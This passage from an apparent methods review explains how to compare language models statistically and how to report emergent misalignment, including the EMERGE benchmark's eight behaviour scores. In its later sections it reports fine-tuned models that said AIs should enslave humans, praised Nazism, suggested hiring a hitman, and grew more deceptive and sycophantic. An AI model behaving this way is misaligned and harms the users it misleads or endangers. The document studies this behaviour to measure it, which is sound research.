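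Leaving out the random slope also makes the average look too certain. The published standard error for the effect on copying errors is 0.16 on the log-odds scale, which reflects the number of trials. If the true effects in different models had a standard deviation of 1.5 on that scale, the choice of six models alone would add a standard error of 1.5/√6, or about 0.61, to any claim about models in general.

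Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that six models give an imprecise estimate of the variation in level, and that their results are specific to the models they tested. But their check shows only that the average effect survives a different treatment of the levels. They did not test whether the effect itself is stable across models, either here or in their second experiment, where corrective feedback had very different consequences. Llama 3.3 70B became slightly better at telling the two sources apart, while Gemma 3 12B began to confuse them systematically and did worse than chance. Adding a random slope would allow the effect to vary between models, but six models would give a poor estimate of its standard deviation too, so it is safer to report the six effects separately.

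### Hierarchical Bayesian estimates

A hierarchical Bayesian model has the same structure as the random-effects model but adds prior distributions for μ and τ, which state how plausible different values are before the data come in. Fitting it gives a probability distribution for μ, for τ and for each language model's own effect. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a general framework of this kind for AI evaluations. In these evaluations, repeated answers are nested within test items, items within tasks, and tasks within domains, and the whole structure repeats for each language model (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*).

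The main practical benefit is partial pooling, which moves each model's estimate towards the average, and moves noisy estimates further. With μ and τ fixed, the new estimate is:

B × yⱼ + (1 − B) × μ, where B = τ²/(τ² + sⱼ²)

Among the eight models in the persona study, Kimi-K2.6 has a ratio of 0.153 with a large standard error, so B is only 0.20 and its estimate drops to 0.085. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has a small standard error, so its estimate only moves from 0.057 to 0.059. The range across all eight shrinks from 0.022–0.163 to about 0.033–0.104. The worst result in a noisy table is probably partly due to chance, and partial pooling corrects for that. It can also pull a real exception towards the average, so the report should keep the raw estimates. Unlike this formula, a full Bayesian analysis also carries the uncertainty about μ and τ into every estimate.

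Writers who call an analysis "hierarchical" should name the layers it pooled, because the word does not always mean pooling across models. For example, Pilditch's software, optstop, pools the items within each combination of model and task but keeps the combinations separate. That gives a better estimate for each model but no estimate of τ between models.

The prior matters most when there are few units to learn from. In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) simulate two models on three tasks. Model B is truly better on one task, which has only 200 questions. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the questions, gives an interval for the average difference that includes zero, while the interval from their Bayesian model excludes zero and correctly favours B.

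But they gave the two models different priors, centred on an accuracy of 50% for A and 52.5% for B, and each prior counted as much as 4,000 questions. If both models had been given A's prior, the estimated difference would have been about 0.001, with an interval that included zero, so the better answer came from the prior. Estimates of τ can depend on the prior in the same way, so a study with few models should show how its conclusions change under other reasonable priors.

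### The scale can reverse the ranking

Suppose an intervention raises the rate of a fault from 5% to 10% in one model and from 50% to 55% in another. Which effect is larger?

| Change | Percentage points | Odds ratio | Share of remaining headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 2.11 | 5.3% |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 1.22 | 10% |

The effects are equal in percentage points, but the odds of a fault roughly double in the first model and rise by only 22% in the second. The second effect is almost twice the first as a share of headroom, the largest rise still possible, which is 95 points for the first model and 50 for the second.

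τ depends on this choice too. If a model starts at rate p₀ and its log-odds rise by η, the rate rises by:

p₀(1 − p₀)(e^η − 1) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^η)

Ren and colleagues call this the headroom identity. With η = 1, a model that starts at 5% rises by 7.5 percentage points, one that starts at 50% by 23.1, and one that starts at 95% by 3.1. The effect on the log-odds scale is the same for all three models, so τ is zero on that scale. When a large τ in percentage points disappears on the log-odds scale, the models may differ mainly in where they started.

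Ren and colleagues measured the unwanted shift in probability in five open-weight models that were told the user had no preference. Qwen2.5-32B had the smallest shift, 0.188, compared with 0.253 for OLMo-2-32B. On the items about colour, however, the risk description multiplied the odds of choosing one colour by about 80 in Qwen2.5-32B and by about 19 in OLMo-2-32B. Qwen2.5-32B already favoured one option so strongly that even a large change in the odds rarely changed its choice. Ren and colleagues conclude that its small shift is not a sign of good control.

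Headroom normalisation divides a rise by 1 − p₀, as Domingues and colleagues do for their misalignment scores. Longjohn and colleagues describe a more general rescaling, (raw − low)/(high − low), where "low" and "high" are the floor and ceiling of the score. The floor might be the accuracy of random guessing, but there is often no obvious ceiling below 100%. Longjohn and colleagues take both limits from resampled benchmark scores, so the scale depends on the results used to set it.

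The method suits questions about how close a behaviour comes to its maximum, but becomes unstable near the ceiling. If a model starts at 98%, a measurement error of one percentage point is half of its headroom. Rises and falls can also have different denominators. A rise from 10% to 15% uses 5.6% of the room above, while a fall from 15% to 10% uses 33% of the room below. An average over models that moved in different directions could then show a net fall even if the rises and falls were equal in percentage points.

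Percentage points are usually best for describing practical consequences, because they show how many more answers out of a hundred will contain the fault. Log-odds are often better for testing whether models with different baselines respond alike. Researchers should choose the main scale before they see the results. If they also report every model's rates before and after, readers can calculate the effect on the other scales.

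### With three models, show three effects

Three models are too few to estimate τ with any useful precision. Even with error-free measurements and normally distributed true effects, the 95% interval for τ would run from about half the observed standard deviation to more than six times it. With eight models, it would run from 0.66 to 2.0 times the observed value. If three models showed a standard deviation of 5 points, the true value could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 points.

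The estimate of τ can also be zero even when the models differ. If τ is as large as each model's standard error, the DerSimonian–Laird formula gives exactly zero in 39% of studies with three models and 16% of studies with eight. A report that "the effect did not vary between models" may mean only that the study could not detect the variation.

Suppose an intervention raises the error rate by 5, 10 and 15 points in three models, with a standard error of 2 points in each. All three effects are significant, and the estimate of τ is 4.6 points. The ordinary 95% interval for the mean effect runs from 4 to 16 points. With the Hartung–Knapp correction, it runs from −2 to 22. The prediction interval for a fourth model runs from −59 to 79 points, because with one degree of freedom the multiplier t is 12.7. The prediction interval is correct under its assumptions, but it is too wide to be useful to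 a developer.

More prompts would not help much, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of models. Money spent on measuring each model very precisely may be better spent on testing a fourth or fifth. Pilditch's optstop stops testing once the estimates are precise enough. In nine validation runs, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. How much an extra model adds also depends on how closely it is related to the others.

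Firm conclusions about the three models themselves are still possible. In the example, the largest effect exceeds the smallest by 10 points, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 15.5 if the errors are independent, so those two models almost certainly differ. A study of this size should list each model's effect with its interval, test the differences that matter, and leave out the pooled mean, I² and the prediction interval. For the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues measured in three models, that means reporting three separate results and making no numerical forecast for a fourth model.

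## How can shared and model-specific content be separated in internal representations?

Researchers can separate shared from model-specific content by measuring how closely each model's direction aligns with each item on a common list, such as roles the model can play, and then correlating these measurements across models. The more closely the measurements agree, the more content the models share. A difference counts as specific to one model only if it recurs when researchers measure that model again.

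### Why two models need a common list of items

A direction in a model's activations is a list of numbers, one for each dimension. Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, explain why this comparison fails between model families. The two lists often have different lengths, and even if the lengths match, the 500th number in one model has no particular relation to the 500th number in another.

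The cosines between a direction and a set of items don't have this problem. In an invented example, suppose model A has two dimensions and model B has three. The direction for "acts like an assistant" is (1, 0) in A and (0, 1, 0) in B, and each model also has a vector for each of four roles.

| Role | Vector in A | Cosine with A's direction | Vector in B | Cosine with B's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
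| Reviewer | (4, 3) | 0.80 | (2, 6, 3) | 0.86 |
| Tutor | (3, 4) | 0.60 | (6, 2, 3) | 0.29 |
| Bard | (−3, 4) | −0.60 | (2, −3, 6) | −0.43 |
| Ghost | (−4, 3) | −0.80 | (3, −6, 2) | −0.86 |

The two columns of cosines can be compared because they cover the same four roles, even though the cosine between a vector in A and a vector in B can't be computed. The columns have a correlation of 0.97, so the two directions relate to the roles in almost the same way. They differ most on the tutor, which is closer to the assistant in A than in B, so the tutor is the place to look for model-specific content. With only four roles, unrelated directions would often correlate strongly by chance, so real studies need far more items.

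*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) used this idea before it was applied to personas. It compared two sets of word vectors trained on different data. The original vectors did not seem to correspond across the sets, but when each word was represented by its similarities to 300 shared anchor words, its closest match in the other set was usually the same word.

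Kim and Han used 300 prompts as anchors to compare directions for ten properties, including refusal, sycophancy and sentiment, in five model families. The directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine of 0.79 in the shared coordinates, but Gemma's averaged only 0.19 with those four. Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that made the families agree most, so 0.79 is probably a little too high. That choice makes Gemma's low figure more striking, but the figure could reflect either a real difference in content or a poor fit between Gemma and the method.

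### The Assistant Axis in three models

Lu and colleagues used roles as their common items in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of another model, they wrote a list of 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, and five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.

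GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that did not play the role. For each role, they averaged the activations at a middle layer separately over the full and partial performances, which gave a role vector for each group with at least ten answers. The number of vectors therefore varied by model, from 377 in Llama to 463 in Qwen.

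Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the role vectors. The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors differ most, the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible, and so on. A role's loading on a component is the cosine between the role's vector and that component. Lu and colleagues correlated these loadings between models.

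| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two | What the component separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 | Fantastical characters from assistant-like roles |
| Second | 0.89 | Below 0.61 | Collective from individual characters in Qwen and Llama, informal from systematic roles in Gemma |
| Third | 0.56 | Near zero | Roughly, empathetic from blunt in Qwen, passionate from robotic in Llama, solitary from relational in Gemma |

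Squaring the correlation between two models' loadings gives the share of the variation in one model's loadings that a linear prediction from the other's would capture. On the first component, that share is about 85% or more for every pair. On the second, it is 79% for Qwen and Llama but less than 38% for any pair that includes Gemma.

The default assistant lies only 3% of the way in from one end of the range that the roles cover on the first component. On the other nine components that Lu and colleagues checked, it lies between 27% and 50% of the way in. They therefore interpret the first component as resemblance to the default assistant. They define the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 in each model.

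They recommend the subtraction for other models too, because the first component may not always measure closeness to the assistant. Components are numbered only by how much variation they explain, so if two explain similar amounts, a small change in the data can swap or mix them. The low correlations for the third component therefore don't prove that Gemma lacks the distinction found in Qwen. It might appear in Gemma's fourth or fifth component, which a researcher could check by correlating every leading component in one model with every leading component in the other.

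Lu and colleagues also compared the post-trained version of Gemma with its base version. The two can be compared directly because post-training started from the base model's weights. Their first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. But the base model was run only on answers that the post-trained model had written, so the identical text probably accounts for some of the agreement. The similarity still suggests that much of the structure existed before post-training.

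### Do the three assistants have different traits?

Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 traits and listed the five closest to each model's default assistant.

| Model | Five closest traits | How Lu and colleagues describe the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | Emotionally regulated and systematic |
| Qwen 3 32B | Pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | Pedagogical and thoughtful |
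| Llama 3.3 70B | Strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | Socially intelligent and warm |

Gemma's list shares no traits with the other two, and Qwen's and Llama's share only "generous". Two random lists of five from 240 traits share about 0.1 traits on average (5 × 5/240), and about 90% of such pairs share none. By these lists alone, the three assistants are hardly more alike than random draws. The lists of roles overlap much more. "Generalist" is in all three, and Llama's list shares two of its five roles with each of the others.

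Short lists can make models look more different than they are. "Methodical" in Gemma and "meticulous" in Qwen are near-synonyms, but they count as two different traits, just as "methodical" and "goofy" would. A trait that ranks fifth in one model and sixth in another also appears in only one of the top-five lists. If the similarities follow a bell curve in both models and correlate at 0.9 across all 240 traits, the two lists share only about three traits on average, or about two if the correlation is 0.8.

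The complete trait profiles suggest more agreement than the lists in the table. On the first principal component of the traits, which runs roughly from conscientious to impulsive, the loadings correlate above 0.81 for every pair of models and at 0.93 for Gemma and Qwen. All correlations on the first three components are at least 0.70. At the conscientious end of the first component, Gemma and Qwen share three of their top five traits (calm, methodical and conscientious), although their lists in the table share none.

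The table compares each trait with the assistant's whole average activation, which probably also reflects the subject and wording of its answers, while the component captures only one way in which traits differ from each other. So the contrast between a systematic Gemma and a thoughtful Qwen may be real, but it is based on the top 2% of a ranking reported without a margin of error.

A better report would publish all 240 similarities for each model and correlate the complete profiles. It would then repeat the extraction with new answers and call a trait distinctive of one model only if the difference recurred. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares complete profiles for 1,036 concepts. It ranks each concept's similarities to the other 1,035 and correlates the rankings between three models. The median correlation is 0.987, and for nine in ten concepts it is above 0.967. A search for model-specific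 meanings would naturally start with the remaining tenth.

*From Stories to Features* concludes that any of the three models can substitute for the others on broad questions about which concepts are neighbours, but this does not extend to a fourth model. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared the similarities among 21 emotions in twelve small models and found close agreement among five it classes as mature. The post-trained version of another model correlated with those five at only 0.53 to 0.63, and its base version correlated with all the other models at about 0.2.

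### Different characters under steering

The same axis can also lead to different behaviour. Lu and colleagues steered the models by adding a vector to the activations while each model wrote its answer. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally played while still identifying as an AI. For each role, they combined four system prompts with five questions, including "Who are you?", and had DeepSeek-V3 classify the answers.

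Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity. Qwen tended to take on a human persona and invent a life story. When playing an economist, for example, it claimed to come from São Paulo. Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters. Llama was the most likely to leave the assistant persona, and it split evenly between human and nonhuman ones. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama adopted a mystical, theatrical voice. Qwen often kept a human persona for longer but also became mystical under the strongest steering.

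Some of these differences may not come from the axis. Llama often played a human character before any steering, and steering replaced the human characters with mystical ones. Lu and colleagues scaled the steering to the average size of each model's activations, but the same relative strength need not have the same effect in every model. Qwen may therefore have needed stronger steering to have the same effect. A fair comparison shows the mix of characters at several steering strengths, including zero.

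Steering two base models towards the assistant also had partly shared effects. Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B complete openings such as "My job is to". With steering, both models' completions described supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, more often and religious purposes less often. In completions about the model's own character, steering reduced mentions of extraverted and neurotic traits in Gemma and of traits such as creativity and curiosity in Llama.

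### How much does a repeated measurement differ?

The measurement floor is the difference between two measurements of the same model. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a cosine of 0.9 between two axes means that the axes differ. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured this floor in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, where they extracted an Assistant Axis in each of 31 languages. Their main experiments used only Qwen3-32B, so all the axes were in the same space and directly comparable.

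They used 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated. Their English axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the one Lu and colleagues published. That is almost as high as the agreement between two of their own English runs, so using a smaller sample changed the axis little.

| Comparison | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| English, two runs | 0.969 | 14° |
| Swahili, two runs | 0.886 | 28° |
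| Swahili and English | 0.378 | 68° |

The Swahili axis is noisier than the English one, but the gap between the languages is far larger than the gap between two runs in either language. For the other languages, the cosine with English averaged 0.743 and was highest for Spanish, at 0.911. Even that is below the English floor of 0.969, so Spanish may also have a small real difference from English, but confirming it would require a repeated run in Spanish.

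An approximate correction removes the effect of the noise. Suppose each measured axis is the true axis plus random error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random errors are nearly at right angles to the true axis and to each other. If a measured axis has a cosine of c with the true one, two independent runs will have a cosine of c × c with each other. This gives a c of √0.969, or 0.984, for English and √0.886, or 0.941, for Swahili. Noise in both axes reduces the cosine between the languages by both factors, so the estimate of the true cosine is:

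0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.41

If the two true axes were identical, the measured cosine would be about 0.93. Noise therefore explains very little of the difference between Swahili and English.

The same formula applies to the correlation between two models' role or trait profiles, where it can change the conclusion. If two profiles correlate at 0.61, but repeated measurements of each model's profile correlate at only 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.61/0.80, or 0.76.

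The correction assumes that the errors are independent, but they may not be. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, extracted directions that separate pleased from annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They compared directions from native writers' messages with directions from versions that a program had translated into English and back. In all fifteen comparisons, the two directions agreed more closely than the formula predicts for identical true directions, so the corrected cosine would be above 1. The back-translated messages shared the originals' topics and much of their content, so the two directions probably shared some errors.

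Repetition can also fail to reveal a systematic fault. Nobody checked the translations that Yoo and colleagues used, and if a Swahili prompt was misleading, rerunning it would not show that. They did test some other explanations. One was the judge's filtering, since it accepted 82% of role-playing answers in languages that are common on the web but only 38% in rare ones. When they used all the answers instead, the correlation between a language's share of the web and its similarity to English was still 0.774. The way the model splits text into tokens explained only part of the pattern.

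Chinese is an exception. Although it is common on the web, its axis has a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the English axis and an average of 0.51 with the axes of the other languages, which average 0.79 with one another. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese assistant may be more concerned with following rules, but they did not test this.

They also repeated parts of the analysis on two more models. The correlation between web share and similarity to English was 0.83 in Gemma 2 27B and 0.48 in Llama 3.3 70B. The relationship is positive in all three models but appears much weaker in Llama.

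### What repetition can miss

Repeating a measurement with the same method doesn't reveal how much the result depends on that method. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from descriptions, dialogues and narration. In both OLMo-3 and Apertus, vectors from different methods had cosine similarities below 0.5. If one team used descriptions in one model and another team used dialogues in a different model, much of the apparent difference between the models could come from the prompts.

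Yoo and colleagues also tried a second method, which contrasts the assistant with five roles that are far from it. With this method, the average cosine with English for the rarest languages rose from 0.58 to 0.71. Common languages were still closer to English than rare ones, but the size of the gap changed.

A low cosine can also exaggerate a difference in function. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) split 941 people in half and fitted a direction to each half's preferences between pairs of answers. The two directions had a cosine of 0.372, but their scores on new pairs correlated at 0.924. This can happen when the vectors differ mainly along dimensions in which the answers hardly vary. Researchers should therefore compare how two directions score the same new items, even within one model.

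Similar caution applies to the language axes. In a behavioural test, Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen away from its assistant persona in nine languages, using a prompt designed to get harmful answers. Steering along a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful assistance by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis. The difference was statistically significant, but much smaller than the angles between the axes might suggest.

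A direction that predicts well isn't necessarily stable. In Gemma 4 E2B, Said and colleagues found that Yoruba sentiment directions from two halves of the topics had an average cosine of 0.10. A classifier trained on the same layer still identified the sentiment of 62.5% of new messages, compared with 50% by chance. A stable direction may also represent something other than what its label suggests. In another model, one Yoruba direction repeated with a cosine of 0.94 but was almost identical to a direction for sentence length.

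More data makes a direction more stable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for most datasets, directions from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a direction from 500 pairs. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, so directions from two independent samples of 150 would agree less. Splitting the items into two separate halves, as Said and colleagues do, is a stricter test.

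### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

Similar profiles are only one sense in which two models can have the same mechanism. Trott developed his five kinds of correspondence for parts of a network such as attention heads, but they also help show which claims about the Assistant Axis have support.

| Correspondence | Example of a claim about attention heads | Evidence for the Assistant Axis |
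|---|---|---|
| Functional | Heads with the same function exist in every model | Steering away from the assistant leads all three models to adopt other personas |
| Positional | They sit halfway through each network | Lu and colleagues chose a middle layer in each model, so they assumed a similar position |
| Developmental | They emerge after about two billion tokens | The axis already affects two base models, but nobody has traced when it forms |
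| Relational | They come immediately after heads with another function | None so far |
| Configurational | They occupy the same region of weight or activation space | Role loadings agree closely on the first component and less on later ones |

Trott considers functional correspondence the minimum for saying that two mechanisms do the same thing. The other four kinds of correspondence are not necessary, but each one strengthens the case and adds detail about what the models share.

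His Pythia experiment tested two of the five, timing and position. He ran all 36 networks on ten English stories at 16 stages of training. For each attention head, he measured the average share of a token's attention that went to the token just before it, then followed the highest-scoring head in each network.

The resulting curves correlated at 0.99 on average between training runs of the same size and at 0.95 between different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate fairly strongly, so these figures are weaker evidence than the shared time of onset.

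The heads' positions varied more, though not entirely at random. Later layers generally attended less to the previous token, and there were signs of a peak in the middle layers. But these positional results changed when Trott used a different measure, dividing attention to the previous token by a token's attention to itself. The timing results stayed essentially the same.

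## How should the different forms of one behaviour be reported?

When a behaviour takes several forms, a report should give its overall size and a profile of how much each form changed. Emergent misalignment is a useful example because most researchers have summarised it with a single rate, and we can now check what that rate leaves out.

### The first demonstration

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe and extend an experiment they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It claimed that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology,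 and told a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman.

They measured the effect with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o also served as the judge, scoring the harm in each answer. The share of coherent answers that counted as misaligned rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 20% after. In later tests, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

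Those rates describe old models, one training set and one way of asking. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, which resembles the training data, the rate rose in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had shown no effect before. If the user in the training examples openly asked for flawed code, for instance for a class, the model did not become broadly misaligned.

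Other training data soon produced the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used incorrect advice in several domains and found similar rates of misalignment for all of them, higher than for insecure code. According to Domingues and colleagues' summary of that work, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful things directly. Someone who saw only the rates would miss this difference in content and conclude that incorrect advice produces more of the same behaviour as insecure code.

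### How EMERGE measures eight behaviours

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to record such differences. It has 3,202 test questions, about 400 for each of eight behaviours. The questions on hallucination (making up facts), sycophancy, deception and discrimination have correct answers to compare with. A refusal counts as good behaviour for the other four, which are dangerous content, abusive content, anti-human sentiment, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each model answers every question ten times, and two judge models score the answers using separate instructions for each behaviour.

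Some of the thirteen training sets contain insecure code, wrong answers in mathematics and science, or bad advice on medicine, law, finance, education, careers and cars. The others contain political opinions, sycophantic answers, made-up facts and openly evil answers. Fine-tuning eight starting models on each set gives 104 versions. Domingues and colleagues compared each version with its own starting model on the same questions, so they did not count faults the model already had.

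Domingues and colleagues also removed questions on any topic that appeared in the training set, because a model trained to give wrong science answers has only learned its task if it then gets science questions wrong. A single training example on a topic removes every test question on it, which sometimes leaves too few questions. After training on wrong science answers, for example, only 49 CBRN questions remained, so they left that behaviour out of the average. For the two training sets that directly taught sycophancy or hallucination, they left out the behaviour taught.

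Twelve of the thirteen training sets had matched controls, which were fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers. If fine-tuning on those prompts were enough to cause misalignment, the controls would become misaligned too. The controls shifted by −0.023 on average, compared with 0.233 for the misaligned versions. The one large exception was Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code. Insecure code is the only training set without a closely matched control, so part of Ministral's shift on insecure code may come from training on code in general.

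The table gives each model's average over the thirteen sets, as a share of headroom. It lists the behaviours from the largest average shift to the smallest.

| Model | Overall | Decep. | Halluc. | Discrim. | Anti-human | Abusive | Danger. | Syco. | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.462 | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.438 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.406 | 0.333 | 0.354 | 0.311 | 0.275 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
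| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.223 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.200 | 0.207 | 0.241 | 0.173 | 0.083 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.271 | 0.224 | 0.254 | 0.162 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.262 | 0.170 | 0.244 | 0.191 | 0.088 | 0.173 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
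| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Six of the hallucination scores and two of the sycophancy scores lie outside their published 95% intervals, so small differences in those two columns deserve little weight.

Betley and colleagues found more misalignment in more capable models. EMERGE shows no clear relationship with size, and its two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, shifted least.

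Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case of an average that misdescribes a model. Its overall score is 0.079. Fine-tuning had little effect on seven behaviours, which all score 0.066 or less, but the deception score is 0.425. That score is high partly because the unmodified model already gave deceptive answers to 70% of these questions, so a rise of 12 percentage points was a large share of the possible increase. The rise was still about twice that in any other behaviour for this model.

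### What the original rate leaves out

Domingues and colleagues also put Betley and colleagues' eight questions to all 104 fine-tuned versions, with the same judges. The resulting rate tracked overall size well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average EMERGE score, or 0.90 when the rate came from a longer list of 56 questions. Versions with identical rates typically differed by 0.041 in their average score, compared with 0.243 for versions with different rates. Anyone who only wants to know which models shifted most can use the eight questions and save a lot of computing time.

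The rate was much less informative about content. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of versions with identical rates, and the median difference on the behaviour where each pair differed most was 0.28. Noise always makes the largest of eight differences somewhat greater than zero, so they measured a floor by scoring the same version on different random samples of the questions. The floor was 0.07, a quarter of the observed difference. Since each version comes from a single training run, some of the remaining 0.21 may still be chance variation between training runs.

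About a quarter of all pairs had identical rates. Many of these are probably two versions that gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. If so, the rate hides differences mostly because it doesn't detect that the models changed. The averages by training set fit this explanation. Insecure code, the original training set, had an average rate of 0.00 across the eight models but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. One of the mathematics sets also had a rate of 0.00 and raised deception by 0.31.

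The rate can also put training sets in the wrong order. Bad financial advice had a rate of 0.18, slightly above the 0.17 for sycophantic answers, but the sycophantic answers caused an average shift more than twice as large. The rate and the EMERGE average ranked 21% of pairs of training sets in opposite orders. The orders may differ partly because the rate describes the model after fine-tuning, while EMERGE measures how much fine-tuning changed it.

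The profiles looked more alike at high rates. Five versions with rates between 0.45 and 0.48 had largely overlapping profiles, perhaps because models that misbehave in most ways have fewer ways to differ from each other.

### Comparing two models in size and shape

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B have similar overall scores (0.236 and 0.217). The next table compares their profiles and gives each behaviour's approximate rate before and after fine-tuning, calculated from the published starting rates and average changes.

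| Behaviour | Qwen3-8B score | Gemma-3-4B score | Qwen3-8B rate | Gemma-3-4B rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.320 | 0.271 | 35% → 55% | 46% → 61% |
| Sycophancy | 0.223 | 0.005 | 26% → 42% | 48% → 48% |
| Deception | 0.408 | 0.583 | 56% → 74% | 41% → 75% |
| Dangerous content | 0.172 | 0.105 | 7% → 23% | 10% → 20% |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.235 | 0.254 | 0% → 24% | 1% → 26% |
| Abusive content | 0.178 | 0.162 | 1% → 19% | 1% → 17% |
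| Discrimination | 0.245 | 0.224 | 7% → 30% | 17% → 36% |
| CBRN | 0.036 | 0.024 | 7% → 10% | 9% → 11% |

Size can be separated from shape by subtracting one column of scores from the other, squaring the eight differences and adding them up, which gives 0.086. The average difference is 0.024. If every behaviour had differed by that amount, the sum would have been 8 × 0.024², or about 0.0045. So size accounts for about 5% of the distance between the two profiles and shape for the other 95%. Sycophancy and deception contribute 91% of the total. For Ministral-3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, size accounts for 86%, so a report could fairly describe Ministral as a stronger case of roughly the same thing.

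A correlation would have missed the differences between Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Their profiles correlate at 0.84 because both models moved a lot on deception and very little on CBRN. With only eight behaviours, it is better to name the ones that differ.

The rates in the last two columns show that the two models ended up rather similar, although fine-tuning changed them differently. Gemma-3-4B was sycophantic in about 48% of answers both before and after fine-tuning, so its sycophancy score of 0.005 reflects little change rather than resistance to flattery. Qwen3-8B's sycophancy rate rose to about 42%. Deception rose by almost twice as many points in Gemma-3-4B as in Qwen3-8B, but both ended near 75%. Researchers studying the effect of fine-tuning need the scores, while developers choosing between the fine-tuned models need the final rates.

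The overall score also depends on which behaviours are included. Without sycophancy, the plain average of the other seven scores would be 0.228 for Qwen3-8B and 0.232 for Gemma-3-4B, which would reverse their order. A report should list the behaviours in the average and their weights. One table can show both the size and the profile, with the overall score in the first column, the behaviours in the same order for every model, and an interval for each score. A row for the benign controls helps readers judge what fine-tuning does on its own.

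For these two models, a short summary might read: "The overall shift was similar (0.236 and 0.217). Sycophancy rose in Qwen3-8B but not in Gemma-3-4B, which was already more sycophantic, and deception rose more in Gemma-3-4B."

### Coding open-ended answers

Researchers who check answers against a fixed list of behaviours will miss any that aren't on it. To find out what forms a behaviour takes, they have to read open-ended answers and sort them into categories, which social scientists call coding. A reader who knows which model wrote an answer and invents categories along the way will tend to find the differences they expect. The following procedure guards against that.

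1. Draw two separate samples of answers, with the same prompts and the same number of answers from each model. Use the first only to develop the categories.
2. Write a codebook. Each category needs a definition, a clear example, and a rule for borderline cases. Advice to hire a hitman might go under "recommends violence" and the claim that AIs should rule the world under "AI supremacy". The codebook also has to say whether an answer can have more than one code.
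3. Fix the codebook, then apply it to the second sample. Categories that fit the first sample well may partly describe its accidents.
4. Remove model names from the answers, including any the models mention themselves, and shuffle the answers. Coders may still recognise a model by its style, so ask them to guess which model wrote some of the answers and report how often they were right.
5. Include an "other" category, and report how often coders used it for each model. If "other" covers 3% of one model's answers and 25% of another's, the codebook was built around the first model. Revise it and apply it to a third sample.
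6. Have at least two people code the answers independently, and calculate their agreement before they discuss any disagreements.

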